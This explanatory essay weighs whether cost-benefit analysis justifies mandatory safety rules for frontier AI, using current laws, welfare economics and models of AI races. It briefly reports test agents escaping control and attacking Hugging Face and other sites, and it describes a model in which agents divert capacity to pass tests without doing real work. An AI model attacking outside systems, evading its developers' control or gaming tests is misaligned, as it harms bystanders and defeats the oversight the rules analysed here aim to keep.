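# Can Cost-Benefit Analysis Justify Mandatory Safety Rules for Frontier AI?

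## Frontier AI safety rules and the people they affect

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model does many kinds of work, from writing software to screening potential drugs, and its developer cannot predict every use. The European Union and three American states have enacted laws that require the companies building frontier models to take some safety measures. A mandatory safety measure is a legal duty on a developer, such as testing a model, submitting to an outside audit, reporting incidents or holding back a release.

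Governments commonly judge mandatory safety rules by cost-benefit analysis, in official documents called impact assessments. An analyst expresses a policy's effects in money and compares the total gains with the total losses. This method is somewhat difficult to apply to frontier AI rules because the people who pay for a rule are mostly not the people it protects, and few in either group agreed to their share of the gains or losses.

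### The laws as they stand in December 2026

Legislators have had to define "most capable" in terms a lawyer can check, and most have settled on computing power, an imperfect measure of capability but one that a developer knows before training starts. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

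The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce them, as Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Enforcement started on August 2, 2026. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict access to a model, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24. It asked extra questions of providers of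 models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The extent of the European duties is still disputed. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in November that the provider of a very capable model must have external experts test it, the Portuguese outlet ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But the think tank CSIS compared nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found no such requirement in the text of the EU AI Act. The two readings may be compatible, since a provider can meet its duties by following an EU code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

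Lawyers also disagree about models still in testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official says the Act does not apply during tests but does apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the example of July 2026, when some 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models under test attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

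In the United States, the mandatory rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to protect whistleblowers and to publish a safety framework, which describes how they assess and reduce severe risks. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and large developers must register with the state by then. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* sets out the main duties. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of a model. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Attorney General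 can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, well below the European ceiling on fines.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require developers to retain an independent auditor every year. Most of the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists requirements for the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and publication of the report. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act, which is different from testing whether the model is safe. According to CSIS, drafts of the California and New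 York laws also required developers to use outside evaluators, but legislators removed the requirement from both before they were signed.

The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary arrangements. According to CSIS, an order of June 2026 set up a scheme in which participating companies give the government access to models before release. Companies are not legally required to join. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has evaluation agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. On December 2, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

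That may change in the new Congress. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. A November outline by Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

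New York's Act does not forbid a developer to release a model that the developer itself has found dangerous. The developer must assess the risk, publish a summary and follow its own framework. Campaigners still ask for a general power to halt releases. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions a business leaders' group that wants government authority to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models. The European power to restrict access is the closest equivalent in force.

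### How cost-benefit analysis works

Suppose that each of the 100,000 residents of a town would pay up to $100 a year to cut their own risk of dying that year by 1 in 100,000. That $100 is their willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get a benefit or avoid a harm. Across the town it comes to $10 million, and the town can expect one death fewer. Dividing what each person would pay by the size of the cut gives the same figure:

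$100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

Economists call this the value of a statistical life (VSL), and US agencies use roughly $10 million. The life is "statistical" because nobody knows which resident the measure will save, and the figure is not a price that anyone has put on their own certain death. If a safety rule would achieve this cut in risk for $6 million, the analysis shows a net gain of $4 million and the rule passes.

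A rule would be less necessary if whoever created a risk also bore it. A developer deciding whether to spend another month on testing will count its own lost sales and the damage an accident would do to its reputation. It has much less reason to count the damage to strangers. Economists call such damage an externality, which is a cost or benefit to people outside the decision that causes it. Hugging Face, for example, was outside OpenAI's decision to run the test that led to the July attack. Externalities can also be benefits. If researchers use a model to find a new medicine, most of the value goes to patients, and the developer collects only what the researchers paid for access. So a developer left to itself may test too little, but it may also undervalue an early release. An externality is therefore a reason to look for a rule, but it doesn't determine how strict the rule should be.

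New York's law defines a catastrophic risk by the size of a single incident, which must kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also come from one of a few listed causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading control. Like the other state laws, it does not work by adding up costs and benefits. Forty deaths a year in forty separate accidents would never meet the definition, but a cost-benefit analysis would count them as a loss of $400 million a year. The New York State Senate bill also provides that a fall in the value of equity is not damage to property, so a collapse in a developer's share price cannot by itself make an incident catastrophic. A cost-benefit analysis has no such exclusion, and it counts profit that the owners lose because of a rule the same as any other loss.

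Some of the large numbers in this debate are not cost-benefit results. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast points out that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. Even if those assumptions held, the estimate would cover only the federal government's finances. A cost-benefit analysis would also have to count everyone else's gains and losses, including any deaths that the state laws would have prevented.

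### Who gains and who loses

The owners of AI developers make the most money when there is no rule, because they can sell a model as soon as it is ready. Under a rule, they pay for tests, audits and delays. In New York they also help fund the regulator, since no large developer may operate a frontier model in the state without "paying the required share" of the regulator's costs. How much of this the owners bear depends on incidence, meaning who bears a cost after prices, wages and profits have adjusted.

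Part of the burden of safety rules will probably reach customers, as higher prices or later products, and some customers may lose a service. At the panel Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, said conflicting state requirements could drive some services out of states where compliance is too difficult. He speaks for an industry with an interest in the matter, and he was arguing more against inconsistent rules than against strict ones. Without a rule, customers get the product sooner and cheaper, but with any defects that more testing would have caught.

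Patients have a particular stake in how soon frontier models become available. New York's legislators listed advances in medicine first among the benefits they expected from AI, in the same findings that warn of catastrophic risks. If a frontier model would speed up the search for a treatment, a rule that delays the model also delays the treatment, and some people who are already ill will die in the meantime. The rule protects these patients from accidents as much as it protects everyone else, but that protection is worth less to people who may not live long enough to benefit from it.

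Bystanders neither own nor use the model. Without a rule, they bear part of the risk and get nothing directly in return. A rule makes them safer at other people's expense. Many bystanders live abroad. The agents that escaped the developers' control in 2026 attacked European and Australian websites as well as American ones, according to Punto Informatico, and in November the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many of the incidents had taken place in Europe. People abroad benefit from another country's safety rules without paying taxes or voting there, but that country's decisions can also harm them. In June 2026, for example, the US government used export controls to block non-citizens from accessing two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable.

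People not yet born would gain the most if a rule prevented a disaster with permanent effects, but they would lose if it slowed medical progress or economic growth that would have benefited them. Analysts cannot observe what these people would be willing to pay for the rule.

These groups overlap. A nurse whose pension fund holds shares in a developer may also use its model at work and fall ill next year, so the gains and losses partly cancel out for that nurse. They cancel out less for a patient who owns no shares, or for a person abroad who will never use the product.

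### Missing consent on both sides

Hugging Face did not agree to have OpenAI's agents attack it, and it could not have given informed consent because the developers did not always know what was going on. ECO reported that Virkkunen said the companies are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

New York's reporting duty will help the regulator more than it helps bystanders. Incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law, and the public will see only anonymised, aggregated information in an annual report starting in 2028. Developers do not have to report an intrusion that costs another company money but injures nobody, unless the damage is catastrophic as the Act defines it or the model deceived its developer to get around the controls in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The Act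 gives injured people no right to sue under it, though it does not affect their other legal remedies.

People who bear the burdens of safety rules have not consented to them either. A shareholder cannot opt out of a mandatory audit, and a patient whose treatment arrives two years later may never learn that a rule contributed to the delay. Elections give such rules a kind of collective authority. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterms in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But election results also bind people who voted for the losing side, and foreigners and future people could not vote at all. Whether the developer or the state is imposing on others depends on which situation is treated as the starting point, which is disputed.

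### An illustrative example

All figures in this example are invented, and costs and deaths are per year. A country of 100 million people adopts a rule that is stricter than New York's because it requires testing and delays the release of frontier models. The rule costs each of 10 million owners $600 and each of 40 million customers $100. It also leads to 200 extra deaths among 1 million seriously ill people, because treatments come later. The remaining 49 million people pay nothing. The rule lowers everyone's yearly risk of death by 2 in 100,000.

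Across 100 million people, that cut prevents 2,000 expected deaths, worth $20 billion at a VSL of $10 million. The costs total $12 billion: $6 billion for the owners, $4 billion for the customers and $2 billion for the 200 deaths among the ill. The net gain is $8 billion.

At this VSL, cutting each person's risk by 2 in 100,000 is worth $200 to that person. The 200 deaths amount to an added risk of 20 in 100,000 for each ill person, a loss of $2,000 each.

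| Group | People | Income | Cost per head | Safety benefit per head | Net per head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owners | 10 million | $200,000 | $600 | $200 | −$400 |
| Customers | 40 million | $80,000 | $100 | $200 | +$100 |
| Seriously ill | 1 million | $50,000 | $2,000 | $200 | −$1,800 |
| Others | 49 million | $40,000 | $0 | $200 | +$200 |

The ill neither pay nor receive any money in this illustrative case. Their $1,800 loss is the value the analysis places on a net increase of 18 in 100,000 in their risk of dying. The calculation values a given risk equally for rich and poor, and it leaves out people abroad and people not yet born. It also depends heavily on the assumed cut in risk of 2 in 100,000, the number a real analyst would find hardest to establish. Since the costs are $12 billion, the rule breaks even at 1,200 deaths avoided, and a cut in risk of less than 1.2 in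 100,000 would turn the net gain into a loss. With the figures as given, 89 million people have a combined net gain of $13.8 billion, and 11 million have a combined net loss of $5.8 billion.

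## When gainers could compensate losers but do not

The illustrative rule has a net gain of $8 billion a year, but it leaves 11 million people worse off. It passes one of economists' two standard tests for a change that affects many people and fails the other.

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and no one worse off. The illustrative rule is not a Pareto improvement, because the owners and the seriously ill lose a total of $5.8 billion. Repealing the rule would not be one either, because 89 million people would then lose. In practice, accepting only Pareto improvements preserves whatever arrangement is already in place.

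In the 1930s, Lionel Robbins argued that nobody could scientifically compare one person's satisfaction with another's. This seemed to prevent economists from giving advice about any change that left some people worse off. According to *The Paretian System*, a history of the theory on the HET Website, Roy Harrod objected that economists could then not even defend the repeal of the Corn Laws, the British tariffs on imported grain. Their repeal in 1846 made bread cheaper but hurt landowners.

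Nicholas Kaldor argued in 1939 that an economist need only show that, after full compensation for the losers, "the rest of the community will still be better off than before". He considered whether to actually pay the landowners a political question, according to the passage quoted in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law. Three months later, Hicks (1939) took up the idea in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* and approved of any "permitted reorganisation", meaning a change that would allow compensation and still leave a net advantage. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, a change passes if the gainers could compensate the losers and still gain, whether or not they do.

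The illustrative rule passes because the gainers could cover the losers' $5.8 billion loss out of their own $13.8 billion gain and keep $8 billion. Hicks also proposed a reverse test, in which the losers must be unable to bribe the gainers to give up the change. The rule passes this test too, because the owners and the ill would offer at most $5.8 billion to stop it, and the gainers would want $13.8 billion.

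Cost-benefit analysts apply the test by adding up compensating variations. A person's compensating variation is the amount they could pay after a change and still be as well off as before it. It is positive for gainers and negative for losers, who would have to receive money. If the sum is positive, the most the gainers would pay exceeds the least the losers would accept. The "net benefit" in an impact assessment is an estimate of this sum, and analysts usually take a positive figure to mean that compensation is possible.

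Almost any way of paying compensation, such as a change in taxes, affects production. Hicks thought an economist should count the resulting loss before approving a reform, a condition that analysts often skip. If each dollar paid to a loser cost the gainers an extra 30 cents, full compensation under the illustrative rule would cost $7.54 billion and leave the gainers with $6.26 billion. A levy to fund it would take about $55 from each customer and $109 from each of the 49 million others. The gainers would still benefit as long as delivering a dollar of compensation cost them less than about $2.38.

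It's not obvious that this levy is desirable. Of the $5.8 billion in compensation, $4 billion would go to owners with incomes of $200,000, and much of the money would come from people with incomes of $40,000. Hicks expected such cases and didn't think losers should always be compensated. But he also worried that reformers had ignored losers so often that progress had left behind "a roll of victims". In the illustrative example, the seriously ill have a better claim to be counted among those victims than the owners do.

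Glick and Lozada (2021), in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics*, describe the Kaldor-Hicks test as a rule for coercive decisions, since the losers have not agreed to the change and the winners do not compensate them. They reject the whole approach and are openly hostile to the use of efficiency in law, but their description of the test is accurate. Its defenders have to explain why the possibility of compensation justifies imposing losses on people who never receive it.

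### When a positive sum misleads

The test also has technical problems, even for someone who accepts its ethics. Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass Kaldor's version. Suppose Ann and Ben are the only people in an economy that makes bread and cheese, and a policy shifts production from bread to cheese. Ann has no use for cheese without bread, and Ben has no use for bread without cheese. Both would rather have one unit of each good than three units of their favourite.

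| Situation | Ann | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the policy | 3 loaves | 1 cheese |
| After the policy | 1 loaf | 3 cheeses |
| After the policy, if Ben gives Ann a cheese | 1 loaf, 1 cheese | 2 cheeses |
| Before the policy, if Ann gives Ben a loaf | 2 loaves | 1 loaf, 1 cheese |

The policy passes because Ben could give Ann one of his three cheeses. She would then have a loaf and a cheese, which she would prefer to the three loaves she started with, and he would still have two cheeses instead of one. But reversing the policy would pass too. Ann, with three loaves again, could give Ben one of them. He would then have a cheese and a loaf, which he would prefer to three cheeses, and she would have two loaves instead of the one she had under the policy.

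Scitovsky required that a change pass the compensation test and that its reversal fail it. This prevents contradictions between two options, but rankings of three can still be inconsistent. As HET Website explains, William Gorman showed in 1955 that option A can beat B, and B can beat C, without A beating C. A government choosing between audits, compulsory testing and a delay could face this problem. Paul Samuelson had already proposed a stricter condition that avoids both problems, but it leaves many pairs of options unranked.

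Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that the sum of compensating variations can be positive even when the gainers cannot compensate the losers. In an invented example, Cara has 20 loaves and 5 cheeses, and Dev has 4 of each. Dev eats only sandwiches made from one loaf and one cheese. Cara's satisfaction depends on her number of loaves multiplied by her number of cheeses, so she would be just as satisfied with 40 loaves and 2.5 cheeses. Neither can gain from a trade without making the other worse off.

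A policy now moves 4 loaves and 4 cheeses from Cara to Dev. This makes cheese scarce for Cara, and its price rises from $4 to $16 while a loaf stays at $1. At the new prices, Dev's gain is worth $68. Cara needs only $48 to be as well off as before, because added to her remaining $32 worth of food, it would buy her 40 loaves and 2.5 cheeses. The sum is $68 − $48 = $20, so the policy seems to pass. But the economy contains only 24 loaves, so Cara cannot buy 40. Reversing the policy also has a positive sum, because at the old prices Cara would gain $24 and Dev would lose $20.

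Adding up gains and losses reliably shows whether gainers could compensate losers if a policy leaves relative prices unchanged, according to the New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, and cost-benefit studies normally assume that it does. The assumption seems reasonable for the illustrative rule, whose $12 billion cost is less than 0.2 percent of the country's $7.2 trillion total income. It would be less reasonable for a ban that held back frontier models for many years, since that could change the price of programming or drug research relative to most other prices.

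A more practical difficulty is that willingness to pay depends on wealth. Hemel's *Wealth, Schmealth, Welfare, and Schmelfare* considers two people who benefit equally from a cut of 1 in 10 million in their risk of death. If the person with an income of $50,000 would pay $1 for it, the person with $100,000 would pay $2, on the common assumption that an extra dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the income. Bar-Gill's *Willingness to Pay* reports that an American at the 70th percentile of wealth has 14.7 times as much as one at the 30th. If the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to wealth, a policy that helps the richer person could rank above one that would do the poorer person 14 times as much good in a cost-benefit analysis.

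Hicks wanted to avoid this kind of weighting. He pointed out that adding up different people's satisfactions requires giving each person a weight, and that equal weights are only one choice among many. Using willingness to pay reintroduces weights and gives richer people larger ones.

The illustrative example avoids some of this because it uses one VSL for everyone. Suppose instead that willingness to pay were proportional to income, with the same average of $200 for the cut in risk. Each owner would pay about $555 for the cut, and each of the 49 million others would pay about $111. The owners' net loss would shrink from $400 to about $45 each, even though their costs and safety had not changed. The rule would still pass, with gains of $10.3 billion against losses of $1.7 billion.

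Bar-Gill finds that a uniform VSL is the better guide to people's well-being when someone else pays for the policy, as the owners partly do here. It is less reliable when the people who benefit also pay. An illustrative customer with an income of $28,000 would pay only about $78 for the extra safety, but the rule costs that customer $100. An analyst using the uniform $200 would still record a gain. A uniform VSL is arguably fairer, but it weakens the link between the cost-benefit total and the compensation test, because some people could not or would not pay the amount the analyst assigns to them. Some analysts weight dollars by income instead, which also gives up that link.

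### The argument that losses even out

In 1941 Hicks defended the test even when nobody pays compensation. If a society follows the test consistently, he argued, the people who lose from one policy will gain from others, and in the long run nearly everyone will be better off. The argument has four premises:

1. The government applies the test to many policies.
2. People who lose from one policy are no more likely than anyone else to lose from the next.
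3. No single loss is too large for later gains to make up.
4. The losers are still there to collect those gains.

If all four conditions hold, the argument is strong. If 100 policies had the same gains and losses as the illustrative rule, and a separate lottery for each one assigned people to the four groups, the average person would end up $8,000 ahead and only about 3 people in 1,000 would end up behind.

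The critic I. M. D. Little replied that the losers have no guarantee of a later gain. The second premise matters most here. If the groups stayed the same through all 100 policies, each seriously ill person would lose $180,000 in total and each of the 49 million others would gain $20,000. Real policies fall somewhere between that case and the one the premise assumes. The owners of AI developers have high incomes and varied interests, and they will probably gain from many other government decisions. The seriously ill have less time to gain from later policies, and the fourth premise is false for the 200 who die because of the illustrative rule.

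### The argument that taxes redistribute more cheaply

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who study law and economics, argued in 1994 that a government that dislikes how a rule distributes gains and losses should correct this through taxes and benefits and leave the rule alone. They did not claim that the losses would even out by themselves.

One argument for leaving redistribution to the tax system starts from the premise that redistribution discourages some work. A rule that costs people more as they earn more weakens the incentive to earn in the same way as an income tax. But when lawmakers bend a safety rule to help a particular group, they also make the rule worse by requiring too much testing or too little. An income tax does not have that problem. The government can therefore reach the same distribution at a lower cost by adopting the rule with the largest total gain and then adjusting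 taxes. This helps the losers only if the legislature actually adjusts taxes.

For example, suppose an exemption for medical models would spare the ill their $1.8 billion loss but cut the illustrative rule's net gain from $8 billion to $6 billion. The government could instead keep the strict rule and pay the ill $1.8 billion. At 30 cents lost per dollar, the payment would waste $540 million and leave a net gain of $7.46 billion. That is $1.46 billion more than the exemption would leave, provided the government actually makes the payment.

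Compensating the losers through taxes and benefits may be difficult, because tax authorities can observe income much more easily than they can identify who would have recovered if a treatment had arrived earlier. A general tax cut for people earning $50,000 would mostly go to people who are well. Taxes and benefits also do little for people abroad.

Economists often treat the rule with the largest sum of compensating variations as the one that makes society richest, but Hemel points out that the standard sum leaves out the cost of redistributing. In his example, a pollution rule costs a person earning $100,000 a net $9 and gives a person with no income a net $11, for a sum of +$2. But the rule also makes a high income slightly less attractive, as if the government had raised income tax by 0.02 percentage points. On typical estimates of how people respond to taxes, the high earner would earn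 $10 less. The high earner hardly minds, because working less has its own value, but at a tax rate of 40 percent the government loses $4 in revenue. Subtracting this $4, which economists call deadweight loss, from the $2 sum leaves society $2 poorer.

The same arithmetic would cut the illustrative rule's net gain from $8 billion to $2.6 billion a year. The net effect per head falls from a gain of $200 at an income of $40,000 to a loss of $400 at $200,000, which is roughly like a 0.375 percent surtax. With Hemel's tax rate and his estimate of how people respond, the deadweight loss would be about $5.4 billion a year. This estimate of the loss is probably too high, since it assumes that every difference between the groups comes from income, and some people inherited their shares and would own them whatever they earned. But even half that loss would be worth reporting.

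Hemel thinks an analyst should count both the deadweight loss and the benefit of moving money to people who need it more, or count neither. The standard sum counts neither, which gives a good estimate of the effect on well-being in two situations. One is when taxes already redistribute the right amount, so the benefit and cost of a little more redistribution cancel out. The other is when Congress responds to a rule by changing taxes until it has undone the rule's redistribution. Critics of the standard sum find both situations implausible. Hemel answers that an analyst who counts every distributional effect as permanent makes an equally extreme assumption, that Congress never responds.

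Kaplow and Shavell's argument is therefore weaker than it first appears, but it still holds for the money costs of a safety rule. If the illustrative rule costs customers too much, a tax cut can return the excess.

### Losses that nobody can repay

A catastrophe is a harder case for both defences. Suppose a frontier model helps cause a disaster that kills 1 million of the illustrative country's 100 million people. At a VSL of $10 million, the loss is $10 trillion, which is more than the country earns in a year. The government could not raise that much in taxes, and even if it did, it could pay only the families of the dead, not the people who died.

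Compensation is easier to imagine before a disaster, because people do accept money for small risks, as workers in dangerous jobs do. In principle, a developer could pay everyone its model puts at risk. But the payment people require rises faster than the risk. A person who would accept $200 for an added 2 in 100,000 chance of dying would probably refuse $5 million for a 50 percent chance, although both offers imply the same VSL. Many people would refuse any amount for certain death. Their compensating variation then has no finite value, so an analyst cannot include it in the sum.

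The evening-out argument fails for a different reason, which is that a disaster could leave no later policies to make up for the loss. Suppose a government repeatedly allows releases without testing, and each decision has a positive expected gain but also a 1 percent chance of a disaster that ends the series. After 100 such decisions, the chance of having avoided the disaster is only about 37 percent. After a smaller disaster the series would continue and survivors might eventually recover their losses, but later gains could not compensate the people who had died.

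The impossibility of compensating the dead counts more heavily against leaving dangerous models unregulated than against the illustrative rule, because $10 billion of the rule's $12 billion cost is money, which the government could return through the tax system. But the rule also leads to 200 deaths a year among the seriously ill, and nobody can compensate those people either. Anyone who rejects the Kaldor-Hicks test on this ground has to apply the same objection to the deaths that a safety rule causes.

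## Calculations that find AI safety worth its cost

Economists who study AI catastrophes have mostly set compensation aside and asked whether spending on safety is worth its total cost. Several find that it is, by a wide margin. But justifying a mandatory rule also requires a reason to think developers would do too little without one.

### Why developers might do too little

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of finishing first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and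 is more dangerous.

When few firms are racing to achieve AGI, a firm can expect to gain from achieving it. Past a critical number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value even for the firm that achieves it, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

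As a hypothetical example, suppose a firm would gain $100 billion from winning the race to AGI if no catastrophe follows, a catastrophe would cost it $500 billion, and the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent. Winning then has an expected value of −$20 billion. But if rivals will build AGI regardless, staying out has an expected value of −$100 billion, while entering with a one-in-five chance of winning has an expected value of −$84 billion. The firm would enter even if doing so raised the chance of a catastrophe by 3 percentage points. Everyone outside the industry would bear that extra risk too, but without any chance of winning the $100 billion.

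Firms in this position can benefit from a rule that binds all of them. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, if one firm credibly commits to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down too. In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, they can also make it safer, because firms spend some of those resources on safety. A cap on computing power could therefore raise the risk when there are few firms, even though it could lower it when there are many.

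*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can either hasten or delay AI releases. An advantage to moving first can cause premature releases, especially when firms' technologies are similar, but firms may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines everyday errors, not catastrophes, in chatbots that businesses such as travel agencies build on a supplier's AI model. The supplier may invest too little in safety because its fees capture only part of the benefit, while competition generally leads the businesses to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. A legal minimum raises safety in this analysis, but a strict one could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market.

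### When the market invests too much in AI, and when too little

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, finds a gap between private and social returns even without a race. Firms in his model give computing capacity to AI agents, which divert some of it to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without doing the intended work. The more capacity the agents divert across the economy, the more likely a loss that affects everyone becomes. Each firm is too small to change that probability noticeably, so it ignores its own contribution when deciding how much AI capacity to install.

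Extra capacity harms other people directly by making the common loss more likely. It also leads the agents to divert more, because a likelier loss reduces the expected profit from useful work but leaves the reward for passing the test unchanged. When every firm expands at once, wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and increases diversion further. In Pinter's numerical example, the last unit of capacity takes 0.200 units of well-being to build and brings society only 0.141, and society would do best with about 14 percent less capacity than the firms choose.

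This result can reverse when the economy has two sectors. Suppose makers of consumer devices install more AI. They produce more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. Useful software work then pays better, so the agents in software firms divert less capacity. If this reduction exceeds the extra diversion among device makers, the expansion makes everyone safer, and the market had been investing too little in devices. In Pinter's example, a small charge on AI capacity raises human welfare if applied to one sector but lowers it if applied to the other. The reversal disappears if buyers can easily substitute one product for the other.

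It can also reverse with a single sector, if a small rise in expected diversion leads the agents to divert even more than expected. This case is probably less important in practice, because it occurs at an unstable point where small errors in expectations grow.

Pinter's model also implies that mandatory checks need not increase welfare. If all firms spend more on verifying what their agents do and keep the same AI capacity, wages rise and partly undo the improvement. Shifting a small amount of money from capacity to verification can increase welfare. Pinter asked frontier language models for plausible values for the one-sector version, and their central answers implied little diversion. These values make the assumptions explicit, but they don't measure how AI agents behave.

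These models give good reasons to expect too little safety without a rule, especially when the prize for finishing first is large, but none measures the size of the shortfall.

### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, begins by comparing AI risk with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back their activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is at least that high, so a comparable effort might be reasonable. Jones treats the comparison as only suggestive, since the pandemic was short and there is little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount.

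He then multiplies a VSL of $10 million by a 1 percent risk of death, which gives $100,000 a person. This is more than annual GDP per person, which is about $85,000. But the $100,000 is a single sum that would protect the rest of someone's life, perhaps 40 years, so people could spread the payment. Over two decades, it would come to roughly 5 percent of GDP a year. However, people would pay $100,000 to remove the whole risk, and real spending would remove only part of it.

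To allow for this, Jones models one average person who divides income between consumption and safety. A risk of human extinction arrives once, at the end of a period of several years, and is smaller the more the person has spent. The person cares only about their own life. They should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption, which gives the condition

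s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on safety and δ is the risk. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The last term, v, is the value of the person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. With a VSL of $10 million and consumption of $56,000, v is about 180. Jones suggests that η is at least 0.01. With η at 0.01 and δ at 1 percent, the right-hand side is 0.018, so the person should spend about 1.8 percent of income.

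For his main results, Jones replaces the fixed η with a curve on which each further dollar removes less risk. His baseline assumes a 1 percent risk at the end of ten years. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could eliminate more than half. These effectiveness figures are assumptions, because nobody has measured how well safety spending works. The 1 percent risk is lower than the median estimates in a survey Jones cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which were 5 or 10 percent depending on the question.

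| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk, not 50% | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| VSL is $5 million | 8.3% |
| VSL is $15 million | 20.2% |
| Risk arrives after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

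Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk between 0 and 2 percent and a value of a statistical life between $5 million and $15 million. Optimal spending was at least 1 percent of GDP a year in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent, with an average of 8.1 percent. Raising the maximum risk to 10 percent increased the share of runs at or above 1 percent of GDP to 86.5 percent. Optimal spending was zero mainly when the risk was low and spending was ineffective at reducing it. In the baseline, it falls to zero if the assumed risk is lowered to 0.1 percent.

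The 65.1 percent is a share of the combinations Jones chose to consider, not the probability that large spending is justified. He gave every value within each range the same weight.

### A problem with the ten-year period

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the $100,000 calculation. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 per person at a VSL of $10 million. Even eliminating all the removable risk would be worth only $50,000.

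The cause seems to be a mismatch in time periods. The March 2025 working paper's formula for the fall in risk counts ten years of spending, but its cost side counts one year of lost consumption. If the cost also covers ten years, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero, because even the first dollar, which is the most effective, brings a benefit of only about 40 cents. The 1.8 percent from the simpler formula becomes about 0.2 percent a year. The simulations would also produce more zeros and fewer results above 1 percent of GDP.

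Large spending can still be worthwhile after this correction, but the risk has to be higher. Under Jones's other baseline assumptions, the first dollar is worth spending once the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the lower of the two survey medians, the best level of spending is about 8 percent of GDP a year. Jones's method therefore supports very large spending if one accepts the surveyed researchers' estimates, but may support none if one puts the risk at 1 percent.

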